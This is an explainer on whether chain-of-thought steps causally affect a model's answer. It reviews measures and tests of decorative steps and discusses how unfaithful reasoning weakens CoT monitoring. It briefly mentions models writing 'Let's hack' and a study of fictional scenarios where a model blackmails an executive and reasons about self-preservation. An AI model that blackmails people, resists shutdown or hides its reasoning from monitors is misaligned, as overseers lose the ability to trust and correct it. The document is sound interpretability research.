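# When chain-of-thought steps do no causal work, and how to find the conditions that produce them

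## How models write reasoning, and why some of it may not affect the answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, compares it to what a tutor might say to a student. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives a typical example in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes out the Pythagorean theorem, finds a hypotenuse of 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30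 cm.

A model's written reasoning sometimes leads to its answer, as it appears to. But in experiments since 2023, researchers have also found many steps that they can alter or delete with little effect on the answer, and they have begun to call these steps decorative.

### How models come to write reasoning

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human text. Such a model often does better on a problem if the prompt asks it to think step by step. Reasoning models write long chains of thought without being asked, because developers have trained them further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a smaller set of worked solutions. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can verify, and training makes attempts like those that reached the right answer more likely.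 In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's reasoning text. Researchers often study the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because experiments on these smaller models are inexpensive.

These methods shape the text differently. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reinforcement learning on answers treats the chain of thought much as it treats the network's internal state. It doesn't grade the sentences themselves, and changes them only according to how they contribute to a rewarded answer. Imitation favours text that resembles a worked solution, whether or not the model then uses it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, and judge that reasoning training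 has so far shaped chains of thought less than pre-training has. A model may therefore write one sentence because it helps produce the answer and another because worked solutions usually contain one like it, and a reader can't easily tell them apart.

### Written steps as working memory

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, that every layer reads and updates. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the activations at the bottom of the stack encode little more than which token is at that position, and those at the top yield the prediction of the next token. The attention operation lets each position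 draw information from the positions before it.

Every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the next token is to get right. A longer prompt adds operations that run in parallel, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that it never increases the number that can run in sequence. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones. A result from the top layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A model that writes a thousand tokens thus gets a thousand passes in sequence, each able to build on what the earlier ones wrote. This is what Korbak and colleagues mean when they call the chain of thought a form of working memory.

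There is good evidence that models depend on this memory. When He and colleagues erased the whole chain of thought from open reasoning models, accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

A model can still do a fair amount of computation in a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how many elementary operations Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, can perform in sequence between one token and the next. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest, though a trained model may use far fewer. Whether a model can solve a problem in one pass depends on both the problem and the model.

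### Two routes to an answer

Information from the question can reach a model's final answer in two ways. It can go through the written steps, where the model works something out, writes it down and reads it back. It can also go directly through the activations, because attention gives the model access to the question as well as the reasoning. This direct route stays open when the model writes a chain of thought, so a step can have no effect on the answer if the information it contains has already arrived directly.

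To add 36 and 59, a model might write that 6 + 9 is 15, put down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, and conclude that the answer is 95. It could write the same text whether or not it needs these steps. If the model cannot do the sum in a single pass, it needs the carried 1, and changing that to 0 would lead it to answer 85. If its activations already encode 95 before it writes the first line, the steps describe a way to reach an answer it already has, and changing the carry might not change the answer.

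Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude, the company's own model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. That explanation came after the answer, so it cannot have helped to produce it. If Claude had written the same words before answering, they would have counted as a chain of thought, but their wording would not have shown whether the model used them.

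The same researchers found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, its activations contained the intermediate step it wrote about, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that they found no trace of. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method, as Anthropic acknowledges, captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

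Models can also carry out more than one step of reasoning in their activations. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answers 8 without writing the word "spider", but a pattern for "spider" appears in its activations. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. The technical paper behind this post, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that suppressing the patterns that hold such intermediate results hurt performance on school mathematics problems considerably more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its steps. So writing out steps can replace reasoning that would otherwise happen in the activations. Written reasoning and direct answering also seem to draw on much of the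 same stored information. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that *causal grounding* experiments on internal features had similar effects on answers whether the model reasoned in writing or retrieved the answer directly.

Statisticians divide the effect of an input change on the output into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen intermediate, and a direct effect, which is the rest (*Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, 2025). Here the intermediate is the written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) measures the direct effect in predictions about patients. The researchers changed one attribute of a patient's record but kept the reasoning that the model had written for the unchanged record. About 22% of the total effect on the answer remained for an attribute labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone),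 and about 8% for the patient's sex. The thyroxine figure was lower when they also froze the activations at the positions of the written tokens, which means that some of the influence passed through those positions without changing the words there.

The share of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning varies a good deal with the type of hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) examines chains of thought that never mention a hint planted in the prompt. When the hint was in metadata, its direct effect on the hinted answer was usually larger than its effect through the text. When black squares marked the hinted option, the effect through the text was generally larger.

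A simpler way to look for the direct route is to make a model answer immediately and compare that answer with its usual one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does this with a forecasting model, and the two answers matched on 67% of questions. Reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on questions like those in the model's training. The direct route would therefore have been enough for most of these questions, but the model may still have followed its written steps when it had them.

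Researchers can also look for an early answer in the activations with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from them, such as which of four options a model will eventually choose. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on two large reasoning models. Simple probes that read the activations at a single token did little better than chance, but probes that pool information across many tokens could often predict the final answer to easy questions well before the text revealed it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

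### The first tests and the word "decorative"

Two papers from 2023 shaped most of this research. In one, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model used its written reasoning on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. Cutting it short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The dots did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that extra tokens help regardless of their content. However, He and colleagues cite later work in which filler tokens reproduced some of the gains from chain of thought.

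Miles Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the reasoning. In one experiment, summarised by Barez and colleagues, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place. Models often picked that position even when it was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written explanations never mentioned the pattern. An essay titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that later work often cites Turpin's and Lanham's papers, and objects that human explanations leave out influences too. That is a reasonable reply to the finding about omissions, but it does not settle whether a model uses the sentences it does write, which is what Lanham's group asked.

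Both papers dealt mainly with the chain of thought as a whole. Zhao, Sun and colleagues studied individual steps in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (October 2025). They introduced the terms "true-thinking" for steps that affect the answer and "decorative" for steps that don't. To tell them apart, they altered the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. In a later revision of the paper, steps with almost no effect made up over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on a competition mathematics benchmark, and nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. These steps were mixed in with steps that mattered throughout the chain.

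Other authors use related terms with different meanings. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing after it has become confident of its answer, without revealing that confidence. *Drop the Act* (2026) treats this as a question of timing, separate from the causal question of whether the visible steps produced the answer.

### Why it matters which steps count

Whether written reasoning affects the answer matters partly for safety, because developers and researchers read chains of thought, often with the help of a second model, to catch a system that is about to cheat or cause harm. Korbak and colleagues report that models behaving badly have often written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. They consider monitoring less dependable on tasks where a model tends to reason in writing but doesn't need to. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) goes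 further and argues that a monitor is informative only if the chain of thought shapes the output. That seems too strong, since a step with no effect on the answer can still accurately describe what the model is doing. But a reader who finds nothing suspicious in such steps has learned little about how the model reached its answer.

People also read chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They describe a hypothetical self-driving car whose system classifies a cyclist as a static sign but writes in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who relied on that reasoning would look for the wrong fault.

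Unnecessary steps also use time and computing power. Boppana and colleagues used probes to stop a model once it was confident, which saved up to 80% of tokens on a general knowledge test and 30% on harder science questions at similar accuracy. Zhao and colleagues removed the half of the steps with the least effect and trained a model on the rest. On competition mathematics, its average output fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%, although their abstract gives the reduction as 66%.

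These savings are compatible with the large losses that follow when researchers erase a whole chain of thought. A model may need its chain to solve a problem even if many of the sentences in it don't affect the answer. The studies of 2025 and 2026 give conflicting evidence about which problems, prompts and training methods lead a model to write such sentences.

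## What it means for a reasoning step to carry causal weight

A reasoning step carries causal weight if changing it, removing it or never writing it would have changed the model's answer. To measure this, researchers have to decide what to do to the step, how much of the other text to keep and how to measure the answer. Different groups have made different choices, so whether a step appears to matter can depend on the test.

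Suppose a school has 6 boxes of 17 pencils and 9 loose pencils, and a model has to work out the total. It writes three steps and answers 111:

1. 6 × 17 = 102.
2. 102 + 9 = 111.
3. Check: 6 × 10 = 60, 6 × 7 = 42, and 60 + 42 + 9 = 111.

A researcher could change the 102 in step 1 to 104 and see whether the model continues from the wrong number. They could also delete the step and see whether the model still reaches the same answer, or have the model generate everything from that step onward again. The model can then write the same calculation in other words, so this last test shows only whether that particular step changed the answer the model was likely to reach.

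### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary if altering or removing it changes the answer when the rest of the text is left intact. It is sufficient if it leads to the answer even when the text around it is corrupted or missing. The check in the pencil problem is not necessary, because step 2 already gives 111. But it may well be sufficient, because a model that read the check could still answer 111 even if steps 1 and 2 contained wrong numbers.

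The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined sufficiency and necessity as probabilities, and *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies them to written reasoning. In the paper, a chain's probability of sufficiency is the chance that using it would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. A step's probability of necessity is the chance that a right answer would have been wrong if a faulty version had replaced the step and the model had continued from there. The paper also combines the two into the chance that the original chain gives the right answer and the altered chain doesn't. When the original chain always succeeds, this equals 1 minus the chance that the altered chain gives the right answer. In that case, if 3 out of 10 regenerated chains still reach the right answer, the step scores 0.7.

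Yu and colleagues give the example of a model asked to compute 99² + 99 + 1. They call a chain sufficient but unnecessary if it reaches the right result with steps it could have skipped. They used the score to prune solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and cut one model's chains from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0 while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. This is good evidence that right answers to such problems don't require the removed steps, but it doesn't show that the model ignored those steps when it wrote them, because a model can use one method even when another would also work.

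"Sufficiency" is sometimes used differently. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain sufficient if the question adds little information about the answer once the chain is known. This tests whether the reasoning is clear and complete. The paper pairs it with a separate measure of whether the answer depends on the reasoning once the question is fixed. A model could write a complete solution without needing it to produce the answer, and so do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

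### Three ways to measure it

Zhao and colleagues combine necessity and sufficiency in their True-Thinking Score. They use forced answering, which means cutting the reasoning off and making the model answer at once. Right after the step in question, they add the words "The final result is" and read off the probability of *y*\*, the answer that the model reached with its full chain. They do this four times, with the step as written or altered and with the earlier steps as written or altered. If *C* stands for the earlier steps, *s* for the step, and *C*′ and *s*′ for the altered versions, the score is:

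Necessity effect: *N* = P(*y*\* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y*\* | *C*, *s*′)

Sufficiency effect: *S* = P(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|*N*| + |*S*|)

Because of the absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its answer counts as much as one that pushes the model towards it. Zhao and colleagues alter a step by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. They delete steps that contain no numbers, but in the earlier steps they change only the numbers.

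Suppose that, with steps 1 and 2 intact, the model gives 111 a probability of 0.98 if the pencil check is correct and 0.97 if someone has altered it. With steps 1 and 2 corrupted, suppose the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10. The necessity effect is then 0.01, the sufficiency effect is 0.50, and the True-Thinking Score is their average, 0.255. That is far above the 0.005 threshold Zhao's group uses for decorative steps, even though the check made almost no difference to the answer in the chain the model actually wrote.

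Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, propose a measure called Step-Level Reasoning Capacity, or SLRC. It applies to a chain as a whole. Necessity here is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of steps that recover the answer when the model sees them alone:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

In the paper's example, a model writes six steps about the sentiment of a text. Removing either of two steps flips the answer, and one step alone is enough to recover it. The score is the share of steps that are necessary (0.33) times the share that are not enough by themselves (0.83), or about 0.28. A chain scores 1 if every step is necessary and no step is enough by itself. The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models whose internal probabilities they can't see.

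SLRC has no official value for a single step, but the same product for the pencil check would be 0.01 × (1 − 0.50), or 0.005. A larger sufficiency effect raises a step's True-Thinking Score but lowers this product. If the effect were 0.90 instead of 0.50, the score would be 0.455 and the product would be 0.001.

The two groups disagree partly because they test sufficiency differently. Basu and Chakraborty show the model a single step with the original question, and they don't compare the result with what happens when the step is wrong or absent. If the model can answer from the question alone, every step will therefore look sufficient. On film reviews, 98% of GPT-5.4's steps passed this test and only 0.1% were necessary, probably more because the reviews were easy than because of anything in the steps. It makes sense to count a high score on this test against a chain. Zhao's group subtracts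 the probability that remains when the step is altered. This removes most of the question's contribution, so a high value is better evidence that the model can use the step.

A third measure involves no tampering with the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow the idea of advantage from reinforcement learning, where it means how much better an action turns out than the average alternative. They let the model continue many times from the point just before a step and many times from the point just after it, and count how often it reaches the same final answer as the original chain:

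Advantage = P(same final answer | question, earlier steps, step) − P(same final answer | question, earlier steps)

Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from each point. In one chain on a geometry problem, a step that uncovered a sign error in the position of a point raised the chance of reaching the chain's final answer from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. They also define a version that counts correct answers instead of matching ones, but the matching version more directly addresses what produced the original answer. In the pencil problem, if 98 of 100 continuations gave 111 before the check and 99 did so after it, the check would have an advantage of 0.01.

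| Measure | What researchers do to the step | What other text they keep | Score for the pencil check (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-Thinking Score (Zhao and colleagues) | Alter its numbers, or delete it if it has none | Earlier steps, first intact and then corrupted; no later steps | 0.255 |
| SLRC (Basu and Chakraborty) | Delete it, then show it alone | All other steps, then none | About 0.005 |
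| Advantage (Du and colleagues) | Let the model continue from just before it and just after it | Earlier steps; the model writes new later steps | 0.01 |

A step's measured causal weight can depend on how the measure treats later steps. If a model has to answer early in a hard problem, it may have almost no chance of giving its eventual answer, whether or not the latest step is correct. That step will then have a True-Thinking Score near zero, even if the rest of the solution builds on it. When Basu and Chakraborty delete a step, they leave the later ones in place, and those often repeat its result. Removing "6 × 17 = 102" from the pencil problem, for example, still leaves "102 + 9 = 111" for the model to read. Advantage avoids both problems because the model writes the rest of the chain again, but it misses the effect of steps that the model would always write.

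### How common decorative steps are

The latest version of Zhao and colleagues' paper covers eleven models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. A step counts as decorative if its True-Thinking Score is 0.005 or less, which means that altering the step changes the probability of the answer by no more than half a percentage point, averaged over the two contexts. The shares given earlier, over 30% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, use this threshold and come from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Nemotron3-Super-120B had the highest average score of the models compared on MATH, but nearly 30% of its steps were decorative. Most of these decorative steps were calculations.

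The paper also reports that for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on AIME problems, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and only 2.3% above 0.7. The 2.3% doesn't show what share of steps did any real reasoning, because a step that is completely necessary but not at all sufficient has a necessity effect of 1 and a sufficiency effect of 0, so it scores 0.5. A solution in which every line depended on the one before could therefore contain no step above 0.7.

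The remaining steps on those AIME problems must have had very low scores. The average was about 0.03, and the steps above 0.3 account for at least 0.028 of that. This leaves an average of roughly 0.002 for the other 93.6%, or 0.007 if the true mean was closer to 0.035. Most scores for this model are therefore near or below the 0.005 threshold, and a small change in the threshold could change the count considerably.

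Zhao's group has some evidence for a higher threshold. When they tried to steer a model's activations to change how much it relied on a step, steps scoring below 0.03 behaved much like steps scoring exactly zero. A threshold of 0.03 would increase the share of steps counted as decorative. However, some steps may score near zero because of how the test works. In one of the paper's examples, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, in both the intact and the corrupted context. But the earlier steps end with "= cot *x*", which has no numbers to corrupt. The corrupted context would therefore still have contained the answer, so the test could not show whether the check was sufficient.

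*True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a guide in the AI company Thinking Machines' software documentation, is the one attempt to reproduce the results with other models. It applies the method to 50 MATH problems per model. At the same 0.005 threshold, it reports that 59.3% of steps are decorative for Qwen3.5-4B, 55.1% for Qwen3.6-27B and 35.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Between 2% and 5% of steps scored 0.7 or more.

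These figures look very close to the original ones, but they measure something slightly different. Thinking Machines tracked the probability of the correct answer, while Zhao's group tracked the probability of the model's own answer. The three models got only 58% to 70% of the problems right, perhaps partly because output was limited to 4,096 tokens by default. When a model was heading for a wrong answer, the probability of the correct one tended to stay near zero however the steps were changed, so nearly all the steps counted as decorative. In the extreme case where every step in every wrong solution counted as decorative and all solutions were equally long, the decorative share in correct solutions would be about 30% for Qwen3.5-4B and 7% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The true figures probably lie between these and the published ones. The replication supports the finding that a few steps have large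 effects and many have tiny ones, but it does not confirm the percentages.

The results depend heavily on where a step begins and ends. In the original work on smaller models, 12% of self-checking steps in one model and 21% in another scored below 0.005. Thinking Machines found 36% to 57%. Zhao's group treated each sentence as a step, while Thinking Machines split the text at words such as "Wait" and "So". This often separated a phrase like "Wait, let me re-check" from the calculation that followed, and few people would expect the phrase alone to change an answer.

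### When two steps each suffice

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two causes, either of which would have been enough. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, neither stone was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that neither broke the window. Similarly, if a model solves a problem in two ways, removing either solution can leave its answer unchanged, so a test of necessity alone would imply that neither solution caused the answer.

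In a post about their work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe steps as working in an "and" mode or an "or" mode. In the "and" mode, the answer depends on both the step and the earlier steps, so corrupting the step changes the answer. In the "or" mode, either the step or the earlier steps are enough to reach the answer, so corrupting the step changes nothing unless the earlier text is corrupted too. This is why they add the sufficiency effect. With it, a pure "and" step and a pure "or" step both score 0.5, and a step that the model doesn't use scores 0. SLRC is 1, its maximum, for a chain of only "and" steps, but 0 both for a chain of only "or" steps and for a chain the model never used.

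Basu and Chakraborty consider this objection and argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest scores, but they apply their own bound backwards. They reason that if a model had *k* independent routes to the answer, removing one step could disrupt at most one route in *k*, so necessity should be at most 1/*k*. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. In fact, the bound implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity to zero. With a short film review, one of these routes is probably the review itself, which the model can still read.

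DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 55 percentage points when it wrote out its reasoning, yet removing a single step changed its answer less than 4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern scaffolding and suggest that the structure of the reasoning helps while its content doesn't. Overdetermination would produce the same figures, because a number in one step often appears again in the next. Removing all the steps removes that information, but removing one rarely does.

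### Steps that the model would always write

Advantage can miss steps that carry causal weight when a model is reliable. For example, a capable model evaluating the logical expression "(true and false) or (not false)" works out that the first bracket is false and the second is true, then concludes that the whole expression is true. If it succeeds every time, its chance of reaching the correct answer is 100% before and after each step, so every step has an advantage of zero. But if someone replaced the second step with "not false is false", the model might well get the answer wrong.

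Du and colleagues discuss a case like this and don't regard it as a flaw, since a score of zero correctly shows that the step added nothing to what one could already predict about the outcome. That is reasonable if the aim is to find turning points, such as when a model detects its own mistake. But advantage alone can't distinguish a model whose answer depends on every line of a calculation, and which always writes those lines correctly, from a model whose answer depends on nothing it writes. Both have zero advantage at every step, so zero advantage is not enough to call a step decorative.

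One possible remedy is to look only at continuations in which the model wrote something different in place of the step. Paul Bogdan and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2025. Du and colleagues point out that this measure becomes very noisy when the model nearly always writes the same step, because hardly any continuations differ. The steps that advantage misses are therefore also hard to study by sampling, so researchers have to alter the text to find out whether the model relies on them.

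The chance of the final answer after one step is the chance before the next, so the advantages along a chain must add up to the total change in that chance. This also limits how many steps can have a large advantage. If a model starts with a 40% chance of its final answer and ends at 100%, at most five steps can each add more than 10 points, unless the chance falls along the way. Du's group counts a step as consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the chance by more than 10 points, up or down. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in chains that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for mathematics problems with its thinking mode off. A low share was almost inevitable because these chains had dozens of steps and sometimes over a hundred. The low share doesn't mean that the model could have done without the other 98%.

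### Tokens that help although they say nothing

Text can affect an answer without containing any reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers, with 34 million parameters, to solve problems after a row of dots. In one task, the model received a list of short digit sequences and had to say whether any three of them added up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. With twelve sequences, models that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, while models that answered after the dots were right every time.

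To test whether the dots contributed to the answer, the researchers froze most of a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots. The activations at the dots evidently held results that the model needed.

The models learned to use dots only if their training data also included written solutions that broke the problem into parts the models could work out in parallel. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the task, no better than answering immediately. Solutions in which each step depended on the last didn't help either. Extra dots give a model more positions at which to compute, but because every dot is the same token, they can't serve as working memory the way written results do. Pfau and colleagues also noted that commercial models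 of the time gained nothing from filler tokens, as Lanham's group had found.

Later models do gain from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) instructed DeepSeek V3 to directly answer questions such as what Mozart's age at death plus 93 is. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help.

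Brauer and colleagues then looked for the missing reasoning in the activations at the filler positions. They translated these activations into the tokens they most resembled and had another language model pick out the likely intermediate values. This recovered 82% to 94% of the values across four kinds of task and two models. To check that the model used this information, they took pairs of questions that had the same number to add but involved different facts, and copied the stored activations at the dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. What happens at these positions therefore affects the answer, although a reader would learn nothing from the dots.

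So text can have causal weight because of the positions it occupies, whatever its words say. Swapping the dots for the alphabet makes little difference, but removing them lowers accuracy. An ordinary sentence in a chain of thought could work the same way, in which case altering its numbers would have no effect but deleting it might. Even deleting it could easily show no effect, since the rest of a long chain gives the model many other positions to use. Whether such a sentence should count as decorative depends on the purpose. Someone reading the chain to understand the answer can safely ignore the words, but someone shortening the chain can't assume that the sentence does nothing.

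### Reasoning that leaves out a real influence

Conversely, written reasoning can drive the answer without mentioning something that shaped it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* demonstrates this with records of patients who may have a thyroid disease. The paper examines cases where the model, Qwen3-8B, had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis if it answered directly. The model therefore could not have had the right answer ready and written its reasoning to justify it.

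They then sampled many chains with and without one piece of information about the patient. If *p*₁ is the chance of a correct diagnosis with the information and *p*₀ the chance without it, the information must have influenced at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ of the correct diagnoses. For example, if *p*₁ were 0.50 and *p*₀ were 0.40, it would have influenced at least a fifth of them. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and the "query on thyroxine" attribute at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either as a reason. The method can't identify which individual diagnoses were affected.

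The information must have worked mainly by changing what the model wrote, even though the text didn't mention it, because its direct effect, described earlier, was small. For instance, a patient's sex might make one line of reasoning slightly more likely than another, and the line the model follows might then lead to the diagnosis without referring to sex.

The paper therefore distinguishes between needing a chain of thought to reach the answer and needing it to take a particular factor into account. A model might have to write out unit conversions for laboratory values but be able to account for the patient's age in a single forward pass. The chain would then be necessary for the diagnosis but not for age to influence it. At the highest level in this scheme, a model has to spend many consecutive forward passes mainly on the factor itself. The researchers expect the factor would then appear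 in the text, but they have not tested this.

### Decorative, redundant, unfaithful and post-hoc

These cases help separate four words that people often use interchangeably. A decorative step has little or no causal weight on a stated test. A redundant step repeats information the model could get elsewhere. The pencil check is redundant because step 2 already contains the answer. With the invented numbers above, however, it is not decorative by the True-Thinking Score, because the model would fall back on it if the earlier steps were wrong.

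Reasoning is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, for example by leaving out an important influence. The thyroid diagnoses are unfaithful, but the reasoning behind them was far from decorative. Decorative steps can be faithful, as when a model works out 6 × 17 in its activations, writes "6 × 17 = 102" and never uses the sentence.

Post-hoc reasoning comes after the model has settled on an answer. It is often decorative, but steps written before that point can be decorative too. A model that tries one method, abandons it and solves the problem another way may have written several early steps that had no effect on its answer. A model that has settled on an answer can also sometimes change it. If it is confident of 111 after step 2, a mistake planted in the check might still lead it to answer 110, in which case the check would have considerable causal weight despite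 being post-hoc.

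## How the tests work, and how testing can change the result

To find out whether a model uses a step, researchers interfere with its reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They can make the model answer early, delete a step, insert an error, have the model write the step again, or alter its activations. All of these methods leave the model another way to reach its answer, and some make it more likely to use one.

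### Forced answering and deletion

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used forced answering 100 times at each sentence of 20 solutions to hard competition problems. The solutions were written by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If the answers change from one sentence to the next, the added sentence gave the model something it could use at that moment. If they don't, the sentence may still matter later, for example as a plan the model has yet to carry out.

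Deleting a step, as Basu and Chakraborty do for their SLRC score, leaves the later steps in place, so a null result may only mean that a later step repeats the deleted content. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one piece of the question or reasoning at a time and calculate how much less likely each later piece of the original text becomes. The model generates no new text, so this takes far less compute than generating hundreds of new solutions. A positive result shows that the deleted piece made that exact text more likely, but without it the model might still have reached the same answer with different wording.

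### Planting an error

In error injection, researchers make a step wrong and see whether the model follows it. In some studies, they show the model the whole chain and then ask for the answer. With this method, a stated final answer can seriously distort the result, as Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, read worked solutions to school word problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points instead of 76, so most of the original drop came from the answer line rather than the calculations near the end.

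Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. With a correct answer line, the model was right 100% of the time after correct reasoning and 95% of the time after corrupted reasoning. With a wrong answer line, it was right 40% of the time after correct reasoning and 2% after corrupted reasoning. The model was mostly copying the answer line, although correct reasoning made it less likely to copy a wrong one. A larger model, Qwen 2.5-32B, followed a wrong answer line only 1% of the time.

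These solutions came with the dataset, so the experiment shows how a model reads a finished solution, not how it reasons when writing its own. Garcia also recommends first checking whether the model can answer from the question alone. Qwen 2.5-3B could do so on only 6% of the problems. If a model can answer most of the problems this way, corrupting the steps will rarely change its answers, and the test can't show which steps matter.

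Researchers can cut the chain off after the altered step and let the model continue freely, so that a stated answer doesn't decide the result. Renee Jia and Di Mu do this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. If researchers changed 6 × 17 = 102 to 104 in the pencil problem, a model that followed the error would answer 113, which would be good evidence that it had read and used the altered step. Some other wrong answer might mean only that the edit had confused the model. If the model still answered 111, there would be several possible explanations.

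### Having the model write the step again

Resampling, the method behind Du and colleagues' advantage measure, tests a step using only text that the model wrote. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from each point, kept those whose replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning, and measured how far their answers differed from those the model gave when the original sentence stayed in place. A difference shows that writing this step instead of a likely alternative affected the outcome. The answers can also turn out much the same, perhaps because the model made the same point a few lines later.

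In the same solutions, calculations had the largest effect under forced answering, while plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", had the largest effect under resampling. These results are compatible because a calculation can give the model what it needs to answer, but an earlier plan may already have made it almost certain that the model would do that calculation.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem that a removed sentence's content can reappear later in the chain. They studied fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail an executive over an affair and sometimes mentions its own survival in its reasoning. Ordinary resampling made all types of sentence look about equally important. The researchers then resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain. With this method, sentences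 about planning the blackmail had a larger effect than the others, and sentences about self-preservation had almost none. The self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove, and their content usually stopped reappearing after one to four rounds.

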